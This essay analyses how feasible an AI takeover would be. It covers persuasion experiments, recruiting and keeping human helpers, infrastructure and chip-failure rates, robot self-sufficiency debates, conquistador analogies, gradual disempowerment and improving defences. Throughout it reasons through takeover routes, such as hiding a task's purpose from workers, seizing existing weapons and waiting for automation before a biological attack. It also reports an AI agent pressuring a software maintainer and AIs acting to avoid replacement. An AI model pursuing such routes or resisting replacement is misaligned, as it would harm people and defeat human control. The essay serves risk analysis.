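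Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path isn't, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. But they think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for an AI to control a particular person precisely over a long period. This limit matters if a plan depends on one general, but much less if the AI can write to ten thousand strangers and needs only a few to agree, because then it only has to predict the response rate.

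AI Impacts notes elsewhere that people would be at little disadvantage if they were already close to the ceiling on many skills, perhaps with the help of narrower AI. The proofs about chaos establish such ceilings for certain forecasts, but not for chemistry or engineering, where designers can usually choose materials and conditions that behave predictably. Chaos is a good reason to doubt that an AI could plan every event years ahead, but it can't be used to estimate how many experiments a new machine would need.

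### Fewer experiments, or many at once

Protein structure is the defenders' favourite example of thinking that replaced laboratory work. Finding a protein's shape used to take an experiment, and AlphaFold now predicts many protein shapes by computer. But AlphaFold's strength comes from specialised data that scientists collected over decades, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Its success therefore depended on many earlier experiments. An AI could similarly replace experiments in other fields where the measurements exist, but none exist for nanofactories because nobody has built one.

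Where data are lacking, an AI could choose its experiments better. Kokotajlo imagines it starting with a million carefully made hypotheses that all fit the existing evidence, then testing them in the most informative order. *Claude accelerates protein design*, from the AI company Anthropic, provides some evidence for a modest version of this. The company gave its Claude models 15 target molecules and little human help beyond the opening instructions. Over 20% of the resulting designs worked, with rates for individual targets ranging from zero to 90%.

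A 20% success rate is very useful to someone who can run tests in parallel. If every design had an independent one-in-five chance, testing twenty at once would produce at least one success about 99% of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰) and take no longer than testing one. But if the true rate for a target is close to zero, testing twenty designs of the same kind is little better than testing one, and the AI has to learn from the failures and try again. Parallel tests also can't shorten a single long trial. A brewer who fills a thousand barrels still has to wait a year to learn how the beer tastes after a year.

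If better choices and parallel trials cut the other four years in the ten-year example to one, the project would take 1.06 years. That is more than nine times faster, compared with 2.5 times when only the thinking sped up. The size of an AI's technical lead therefore depends heavily on how much it can shorten the laboratory and factory work, which probably varies a lot between fields.

### Mathematics, an enzyme and a laboratory trial

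Mathematics requires almost no laboratory work. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by one of its models, many with proofs that a computer program had verified step by step. Such a program lets a model find and correct its mistakes without waiting for anyone. People still need to check the other manuscripts, which is slow. Some mathematicians also raised objections about originality after OpenAI announced an earlier solution to a famous problem. That dispute doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, but it does bear on whether AI can go beyond what people have nearly worked out for themselves.

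Anthropic's enzyme discovery of September 2026 led to a similar dispute and left much more work to do. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. About 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 to examine more closely, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. An expert would have needed weeks or months. One agent noticed repeated stretches of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria, next to two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unidentified protein. Human scientists then did all the laboratory experiments, and nobody yet knows what the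 system does.

*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, in The Indian Express, reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims that Claude was apparently the first to recognise key features of the larger system around it. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. He says his unpublished research describes essentially the same finding and that he had put drafts of it into his private Claude account. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), in the Irish Times, also covers his claim that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic took the work, and thinks it more likely that the search involved more existing knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's account suggests.

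If Mestre is right, the case is weaker evidence that AI can make discoveries by itself. It would still show that agents can search a large database very quickly, which no one seriously disputes. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. That fits Fodor's view that discoveries come when the groundwork is ready, which here included a large body of sequenced DNA. The agents spent their 21 hours finding an interesting pattern, and Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told reporters that most of the work is in turning such a pattern into useful knowledge.

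Both cases involve experts, but some takeover stories need a beginner to do laboratory work on an AI's instructions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together modelled the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the best large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) of mid-2025, with safety filters off.

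Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. With only nine successes, the trial couldn't measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. The LLM group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model fitted after the trial, pooling all the tasks, estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range around that estimate includes no effect.

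The LLM users struggled most with choosing genetic sequences and materials, because the models often got these wrong. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone do the work helped beginners more than written advice. Later models may make fewer errors, but the trial can't show how much that would help. It also didn't cover experts, who would know what to ask and could catch a bad answer, or an AI that plans the work itself and directs robots or trained staff. Everyone in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory, which an AI working in secret would first have to obtain. The trial is good evidence that in 2025 a chatbot did not make laboratory work easy for a willing beginner, contrary to what some stories assume, but it provides very little evidence about what a million expert-level AIs could do with a research institute.

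### Routes that need no new technology

An AI might also take over without inventing anything. Kokotajlo remarks that if superintelligences needed ten years or more to develop nanofactories, they would probably find better ways of taking over in the meantime. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario make money, break into computers and recruit allies, all of which people already do. AIs could also take control of existing weapons, in which case the fifteen years the F-35 took would not matter, because the aircraft have already been built. Software is the easiest thing to develop quickly, since an AI can often write and test a program on the same machine within minutes.

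These routes avoid the research bottleneck, but they need access to things that people own and guard. A copy of a fighter's blueprints is useless without a factory, and a hijacked fighter still needs fuel and a ground crew. Fodor's evidence therefore counts most against stories in which a hidden AI with few resources invents revolutionary machines within months. It counts much less against Cotra's story, in which Magma puts its AIs to work on chips and robots because that is profitable. The company's suppliers can spend years openly building the plants, and the AIs don't need the plants until they are finished.

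## Who does the physical work

An AI without a body has to recruit people or use robots for physical work, such as servicing a hijacked fighter jet or maintaining the computers it runs on. The more people it can recruit, the fewer robots it needs, and an AI that a whole country obeyed would need almost none. Similarly, more capable robots reduce the number of people it needs. If a plan involves 1,000 jobs and robots can do 990 of them, the AI has to recruit ten people. If robots can do only half, it has to recruit 500.

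### Loyalty and money

Fodor doubts that an AI could find enough people to do its physical work. He argues that Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler owed their power mainly to getting large numbers of people to follow orders. They had personal presence, oratory and a record of success, and he doesn't see how an AI communicating by text or video would inspire the same loyalty. It could use a human front man, but it would then depend on him to keep its followers loyal. It could also use bribes and threats, but Fodor says these are not the main tools of successful leaders. Governments could freeze its money. If it held territory, other countries could blockade it, and Fodor notes that even Vladimir Putin, who runs a large state, has trouble imposing his will.

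Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out that Stalin became a dictator with no more than human intelligence and charisma. A commenter on an online forum countered that Stalin was already general secretary of the Communist Party, waited a long time and strategically broke his alliances. Both points weaken Fodor's argument from presence, because Stalin gained much of his power through an office rather than personal magnetism. But they also suggest that an AI with no office would start from a much weaker position.

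Most physical work doesn't require devoted followers. Couriers deliver parcels for wages, often for companies whose owners they have never met. An AI with money and a company registered in someone else's name could hire them too, so Fodor's point about frozen money matters more than his point about loyalty. Banks usually freeze an account only after someone has connected it to a crime, so the AI's money is fairly safe until someone detects the scheme. Spreading the money over several companies would limit the loss from any one freeze, but each company would need another person to sign its papers, and that person could keep the money.

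### AI against expert persuaders

There is now good evidence that text alone can change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A website then randomly paired them with a person or an AI, without telling them which, for a typed conversation that usually lasted about 14 minutes. Afterwards they rated the proposal again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these final ratings and those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

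| Human persuaders | Background | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Ordinary online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Roughly the top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |

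The debaters had good reason to try hard, since they chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win £1,000. Forty-three returned for a second round after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching cut the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1 in an analysis combining both rounds.

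The AI normally sent 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It lost its lead only when the researchers held it to the debaters' length and speed. It then did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people largely couldn't tell which claims were false. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can write. It couldn't deliver 294 words that quickly in a spoken conversation, so its lead there might well be smaller.

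In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

Most of the persuasion wore off. The researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated their opinions, five to ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People from the fourth experiment got a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how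 much of it they gave.

### From a changed opinion to a secret helper

These results are strong evidence that an AI doesn't need a body or a voice to be persuasive. We can infer much less from them about whether it could recruit a conspirator, who might have to work for months, risk prison and tell no one. The participants had volunteered for a paid survey, and none of them could give up more than £1. An AI could keep its helpers convinced by talking to them every day, but Hackenburg and colleagues haven't tested whether repeated conversations preserve or strengthen the effect.

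The experiments also measure averages, while a recruiter is looking for unusual people. A 13-point shift in average opinion on a policy doesn't show how many people in a million would sabotage a power station. Perhaps very few would, but that might still be enough for an attack.

Finding willing helpers would attract attention, however. If one stranger in 1,000 agreed to help and one in 1,000 went to the police, an AI that wanted ten helpers would need to approach about 10,000 people and could expect ten reports. The police might mistake these for ordinary scams and ignore them. But the most useful recruits, such as army officers and power-station engineers, tend to work for organisations that take suspicious approaches seriously.

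The helpers would then have to stay quiet. If each has an independent 2% chance per year of telling someone who acts on it, a group of 20 has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of keeping its secret for one year and a 30% chance of keeping it for three. For a group of 1,000, the chance of lasting one year is about two in a billion. A large secret conspiracy is therefore a poor plan, however persuasive the AI is. An AI agent has already put pressure on a software maintainer who stood in its way, but threats don't solve the secrecy problem, because they give people an extra reason to ask for help.

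An AI could avoid much of this by not telling people what they were working on. The helper in Yudkowsky's story, who mixes proteins for a customer he takes to be human, has no secret to reveal. Likewise, a thousand people could install servers or assemble motors for a company that looked ordinary. This works for tasks that look innocent, but soldiers sent to defend a data centre against their own government would notice something was wrong.

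### What keeps an AI running

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five kinds of infrastructure on which an out-of-control AI would depend:

- data centres
- networks
- power generation and distribution
- production
- autonomous robots

He thinks an advanced AI would need all five to operate worldwide, though it might survive in one region with only some of them. He drew up the list to show governments what they could cut off. People's control of the electricity supply is a real advantage over an AI, but people depend on much of the same infrastructure, and he expects that an emergency shutdown of power and production would disrupt food, water and medical care for billions.

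In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) defines an AI population as self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. To stay switched on, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace their power plants, buildings and chips. To keep growing, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and construct buildings to house them. The research organisation RAND treats the ability to survive without people as a requirement for AI to cause human extinction.

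In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. Companies already pay these people to mine ore, drive lorries and run chip factories, so a hostile AI wouldn't have to recruit them. But it would have to keep them working after they found out what it was doing, or replace them before then.

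How hard it would be for an AI to get the physical work done depends on how much of it is automated. If keeping AI running takes the work of 20 million people and machines do 99% of it, 200,000 people are still needed. If machines do 99.99%, 2,000 are needed. Cotra thinks that once the number is in the thousands or hundreds, an AI might manage with a few people who had defected to its side or could be coerced. They might not need much skill. She imagines a thousand unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do with their hands.

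Lee agrees that an AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He also thinks a thousand workers is far too few, because the tasks machines can't do are scattered across the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person can't also climb a telephone pole in Canada. An AI that automated 99% of the work could therefore still need far more than 1% of the people.

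### Humanoid robots and unwritten knowledge

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful but disagree about why. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls them, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies aren't good enough either. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. A human body can also work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a robot might have to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

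Cotra says that factories are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. If they make 10,000 this year and double their output every year, they will have built a million within seven years and 100 million within fourteen. This fits fairly well with Lee's guess that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size might need only millions of robots, in which case ten years would be enough. But that assumes the robots last. If each one broke for good after a week, making 10,000 a year would keep only about 190 working at any time.

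Lee's main evidence is the slow spread of earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. They still aren't, and he can't say exactly why. Driverless taxis have also taken years to spread, even though the technology now works. Both cases illustrate how slowly companies expand when profits are thin and regulators have to agree, but they are weaker evidence about an industry as rich as AI. Cotra doubts such barriers would delay automation there by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready.

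An AI would also need knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know, for example, which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems to do these jobs because doing so is profitable. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, already can't keep up with demand from AI companies. She also expects more capable AIs to work out what they don't know by trial and error. Lee isn't sure that automation would speed up the factories much, because he suspects they have already automated most routine tasks.

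If Cotra is right, ordinary business will gradually reduce AI's dependence on people without any AI planning it. But an AI that lost its human workers in 2027 would have to manage with whatever companies had automated by then, and it's hard to say how much that would be. Cotra's figure of tens of millions of people is a guess for now, and she would like someone to map the whole chain from mines to power plants and count the people it still needs.

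### Starting again from a solar panel

Byrnes thinks an AI could do without most of this chain, at least for a time. He suggested to the commenter that an AI could steal money, break into computers and get people to release new pandemics. If the electricity grid then failed, the AI could rebuild, provided it had at least one chip connected to a solar panel and one remotely operated robot that could build more robots and collect more parts.

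The commenter replied that the robots and solar equipment depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. The commenter argued that a takeover would break up the trade that supplies spare parts, and that unless the AIs had automated the economy first, it might be at least 300 to 3,000 years before the AIs could keep producing robots. The commenter didn't explain how they arrived at those figures.

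Byrnes proposed a simpler case to find out where they disagreed. Everyone on Earth drops dead, leaving one AI as clever as John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two robots. Each time the robots find another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. If one robot breaks, the other repairs it. Byrnes argued that solar cells can last 30 years, and that the AI could make its chips last for decades by keeping them cool and free of dust. There would be hundreds of millions more chips in abandoned houses and data centres.

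He accepted that it would take a long time to start making new chips, but thought the AI could use a much simpler method than today's factories do. Electron-beam machines, which draw circuits with a beam of electrons, are far easier to build than the machines chipmakers use now and can draw finer detail. But they are extremely slow, so no company would use them for mass production. An AI with no competitors and plenty of time could fill warehouses with millions of them.

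The commenter objected that the grid would collapse within days and leave the AI without power in two weeks at most. Byrnes pointed out that his AI didn't use the grid. Many home solar systems do shut down when the grid fails, but he thought a resourceful engineer could get around that with car batteries and some wiring. The commenter, who had missed this part of the example, conceded that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, although "painfully and slowly".

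That concession settles less than it might seem, because the example assumes two things that nobody has built yet. One is an AI that matches a brilliant person and runs on a single chip. Byrnes expects future AI to be that efficient, but if it needed a thousand chips working together, it would also need a small power station. Powering even one chip could be difficult. An H100, the kind of chip Meta used to train Llama 3, can draw about 700 watts, while a 400-watt solar panel might average 80 watts over a sunny day and night. Running the chip non-stop would take about nine panels, plus batteries, though the AI could run it more slowly or only by day.

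The other assumption is that the AI has two robots that can repair each other. As evidence, Byrnes mentions a $20,000 robot built by students that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control. That is impressive, but replacing a worn motor in another robot with parts from a washing machine is much harder. Without robots that can do such repairs, the AI could run until its chips failed but couldn't collect more.

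### How fast the chips would fail

Published failure rates give a rough idea of how long the chips would last. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of Meta's training run. Problems with GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing, caused 58.7% of them, or about 246. The run used 16,384 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), so the rate was about 1.5% in 54 days, or 10% a year. If every problem had destroyed a GPU and nobody had replaced any, the share still working after *t* years would be about e^(−0.10*t*), or around 60% after five years.

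Other published figures give faster decay. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's report of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the supplier. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Meta's more recent records that a job using 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes, or 80 times a day. For each figure, the table makes the same harsh assumption that every failure permanently removes one machine or GPU.

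| Failure rate | Still working after one year | Still working after five years | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU problems in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 90% | 60% | 7 years |
| IBM, 2% a month | 78% | 30% | 2.9 years |
| One failure per 18 minutes, from Salpekar and colleagues | 75% | 23% | 2.4 years |
| IBM, 5% a month | 54% | 5% | 1.1 years |

Most of these interruptions don't destroy a chip, so actual chip losses would probably be lower in a data centre that stayed cool and powered. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers, and found that restarting a server usually cleared faults in its operating system. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* also reports 38,236 explicit failures in three months on a ByteDance system with 9,600 GPUs, or about four per GPU, yet the system spent 97% of its time on useful training.

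However, all these data centres had cooling, steady power and staff to replace broken parts. The calculation leaves out shared failures, such as a blocked cooling system, which could ruin thousands of chips at once. Chips may also fail more often as they age.

Losing chips would disrupt training a model more than running one. In ordinary large-scale training, all the GPUs work in step, so one failure stops the whole job. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that leaves only 44% of the time for useful work, although their new method raises this to 80%. When separate copies of a finished model are running, a broken GPU stops only the copies that use it. An AI without repair crews could therefore keep running long after it had lost the ability to train a large successor.

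The commenter's estimate of weeks or months is therefore much too short for chips, though it may be about right for the grid and for cooling equipment. Byrnes's estimate of decades is possible if the AI uses its chips gently and has a large stock. If it started with a million GPUs and lost 10% a year, about 50,000 would still work after 30 years. If it lost 5% a month, only about 2,000 would still work after ten years. The robots would probably wear out first because they have motors and joints, but there are no comparable published figures for them.

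### Waiting for the robots

An AI that depends on people has a reason to wait. One commenter thinks the hard part of a takeover is automating enough of the economy that the AI no longer needs people, which takes much longer than killing them. They argue that this delay is valuable because copies that escaped from a company's servers couldn't achieve much on their own in the meantime, so measures to control the AIs still inside would be more effective.

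Waiting is also risky for the AI, because its developer might discover its plans or replace it with a newer model. Gruetzemacher suggests that a system that expects to be replaced soon may take significant risks. An AI that depends on people for physical work could therefore attempt a takeover early with poor odds, or wait and attempt one later with better odds. An early attempt might fail and still kill a great many people.

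An AI that needs people also has a reason to keep them alive. Cotra points out that AIs would destroy themselves if they killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient. This dependence only protects people if the AI cares about continuing to run and understands what it depends on. It also protects people's lives much better than their freedom. Cotra thinks AIs could take over and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work.

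Needing human workers would not give an AI a reason to keep all eight billion people alive. Twenty million workers would be about 0.25% of the world's population. The true number would be larger, because those workers need food, doctors and much else. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, observed that the industries that support AI are very hard to separate from the rest of the economy.

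The protection disappears if people automate the economy first, as they do in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo and several others. Its AI, Agent-4, stays in its data centre because its developer trusts it to design its successor. By the end of 2027 there is a superintelligence. In one of the scenario's two endings, the United States uses it to industrialise as fast as possible and build huge numbers of robots, which people want anyway. Factories and solar panels eventually spread across the prairies and icecaps. The AI waits for this before it releases biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors.

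Fodor's objections about loyalty and frozen bank accounts hardly apply to this story, in which a government provides the money and workers willingly build their own replacements. The story depends much more on speed. Factories would have to double their output about every ten weeks to go from 10,000 robots a year at the end of 2027 to 100 million a year by mid-2030. That is far faster than Lee thinks likely. If production doubled only once a year, the same events could still happen in the same order, but the attack would come in the early 2040s.

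Cotra writes that once every country relies on a fully automated military, it would be "trivial" for AI systems to take over if they wanted to. By then they would no longer need humans to do physical work. But different countries' militaries would presumably still run on different AI systems, so unless one system could defeat the rest, her conclusion depends on the systems coordinating, as Karnofsky's story does.

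## How much capability is enough

No fixed level of ability is enough for takeover, because an AI that could defeat every army in the world today might lose to the armies of 2040, which may have AI systems of their own. Carlsmith writes that success depends on how capable the power-seeking system is and on how strong the constraints and opposition are. It also depends on what the AI controls at the start, since a system that already runs a country's electricity grid has less left to seize than one on a rented server.

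An AI described as "better than human" could have any of a wide range of capabilities. Carlsmith points out that such a system could still fall far short of "arbitrarily capable", so a reader can accept that an AI will outperform people without accepting that it could do everything physics allows. He and Grace both note that an AI could outperform the best individual and still not match the best organisation, which might have AI systems that do what people want.

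Knowing that an AI is six months ahead of its rivals is also not enough, because the size of its advantage depends on how fast ability is growing. If ability doubles every *D* months and the rivals follow the same path *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). A six-month lead makes it 1.4 times as capable if the doubling time is a year, and 64 times as capable if the doubling time is a month. These figures are only illustrations, since ability has no agreed unit, but they show why people who expect very rapid progress worry about small leads.

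### Hundreds of millions of copies

An AI could match a large organisation by running many copies of itself. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky calculates how many copies a company could run, using computing power estimates based on a report by Cotra. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 317 million years), or about 317 million copies for a year.

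The AI copies would equal about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age. If they run around the clock and a full-time job takes 2,000 hours a year, they could do the work of about 1.4 billion people.

The result depends only on the ratio between the two inputs, and both are very uncertain. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the compute in the report's central estimate. With that central estimate and the same training compute, the company could run about 32 million copies. But he says that using the report's central estimates throughout would give a higher number than his.

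*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* questions whether anyone would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new AI workers that appeared within about a year, and doubts that they would be much use outside industries that can absorb large numbers of knowledge workers. It still describes Karnofsky's conclusion as plausible, and suggests it doesn't need so many copies. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so a million of them could check a plan and all miss the same mistake.

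The copies also start out on the company's computers, doing the company's work. If three other companies each run as many copies, the first company's copies make up only a quarter of the total. So unless one company is far ahead, Karnofsky's scenario still requires rival companies' AIs to coordinate.

### Conquest with a few hundred soldiers

In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that an AI could take over without first becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined. His evidence comes from three European conquerors of the early sixteenth century.

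| Conqueror | Own soldiers | Target | What else helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 on landing | Aztec Empire, with several million people | Local allies, smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 on arrival | Inca Empire, larger than the Aztec | Civil war, plague, a captured emperor |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 | Main ports of the Indian Ocean | Local allies, better ships, more support from home |

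The conquistadors' weapons were better than their opponents' but far from unbeatable, and they knew little about the places they invaded. They also fought among themselves, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo thinks they won through a modest lead in technology combined with greater skill and experience in strategy and diplomacy. He concludes that an AI might need only a similar advantage, perhaps with no new physical technology.

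One objection to the Cortés example is that he didn't conquer Mexico with just 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* accepts this and builds on it, describing conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. On this account, an AI needn't overpower humanity if it can help one group of people defeat another and end up in charge of the winners. But the groups it helps would need armies and a reason to trust it. Cortés's allies resented Aztec rule and couldn't know that the Spanish would later break their treaties.

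Commenters also objected that the conquests succeeded mainly because of disease. By some estimates, it killed 90–95% of the native population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. Kokotajlo responded by limiting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew that limit after reading three history books. His best evidence is Afonso, who had no plague or civil war to help him. But Afonso's conquest was the most limited of the three, because he only wanted to hold ports, not to rule the empires behind them. He also had more reinforcements than the other two.

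The three cases are good evidence that a conqueror need not begin with more power than everyone else. They are weaker evidence about AI, because people may be able to switch an AI off, and the Aztecs had no such option with Cortés. They also don't show how often small forces win. Kokotajlo guesses that half a dozen to a dozen other parties wandered around the Americas, found little, and starved.

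### Power that people hand over

An AI wouldn't need to seize power that people had already given it. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, which gives its author's views and not the institute's, argues that people will connect the most capable AI to anything that makes money or saves lives. The system most able to threaten humanity would therefore probably be running much of the economy already. This would still be a takeover if people meant to delegate the work but couldn't take back control.

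In the essay's example, two investment firms have equally good trading AIs. One has staff check every recommendation. The other follows its AI without checking, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns far more. This assumes that the unchecked AI rarely makes a ruinous mistake. If it had a 20% chance each year of bankrupting its firm, only about one such firm in nine would last ten years (0.8¹⁰), and competition would favour the careful firm. However, an AI waiting for a chance to seize power would have good reason to trade well in the meantime, so people who trusted it would profit.

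Carlsmith makes a similar point with an imaginary breed of chimpanzee smarter than people. The chimps live in a laboratory and design vaccines and election strategies in exchange for food and entertainment. Even people who know the chimps might seize power would be tempted to use them in a pandemic or a close election, and anyone who refused could lose to a rival who didn't. The chimps might gain a lot of influence without deceiving anyone.

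Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change the world, and argue that people can limit its power even as its capability grows. For example, a grid operator could let an AI recommend changes but require an engineer to make them. This is a good answer to scenarios in which intelligence alone gives an AI control. By the MIRI essay's reasoning, however, the operator would eventually remove the engineer because she costs money and slows things down.

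People also disagree about how easily humans could take back control from AI. The essay cites the example of Thomas Edison's death in 1931, when the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes in tribute. After an outcry, President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. If people wouldn't accept two minutes without electricity, the essay suggests, they are unlikely to shut down an AI that hospitals and banks depend on.

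But nobody in 1931 thought the blackout would save their life. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* points out that governments ordered people to stay at home during the Covid-19 pandemic, which was far more disruptive than the blackout. It contrasts that quick reaction with the slow response to climate change. People may therefore give up a great deal to stop an AI if the danger is obvious, and very little if experts are still arguing about it.

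*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without any AI planning a takeover. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, that reason weakens. For example, a government that gets nearly all its revenue from automated factories might ignore a general strike, which a government that depends on income tax can't do.

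The AI in this account needs less capability than in any of the others. It only has to do most jobs more cheaply than people, and it never has to win a fight. But it has to spread through nearly the whole economy, and for much of that time people would still have votes and armies. The Windows on Theory essay argues that voters in a democracy would force the government to respond to widespread economic pain. It expresses less confidence that democracy itself would survive, partly because AI officials wouldn't resign or leak documents when told to target a government's opponents.

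### Defences that improve too

The arguments so far mostly concern what an AI could gain, but its opponents could also gain abilities. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the scenario gives its leading AI almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences barely improve. He notes that the scenario also includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit people's buildings with sensors and air filters.

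He applies this to the scenario's biological attack. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected could cut it threefold, and strengthening the immune system in the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut it 18-fold. By the usual estimate, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity. With all three measures, that person would infect at most one other, and the outbreak would tend to die out.

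The weapon in *AI 2027*, however, spreads quietly before the AI triggers it. If nobody detected it, the threefold cut from early warning would disappear. The remaining measures would cut transmission only sixfold, so each case of a germ as contagious as measles would still infect two or three people. Buterin hopes that sensors able to recognise unknown viruses would prevent such undetected spread. The air-cleaning equipment would also have to be almost everywhere. If only half of infections happened in places with cleaner air, the fourfold cut there would reduce overall transmission by a factor of just 1.6.

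He doesn't claim that people would win such a war cleanly. He thinks a high chance that the attack would at least partly fail could deter an AI that already held a powerful position. It would do less to deter an AI that expected its developer to replace it next month.

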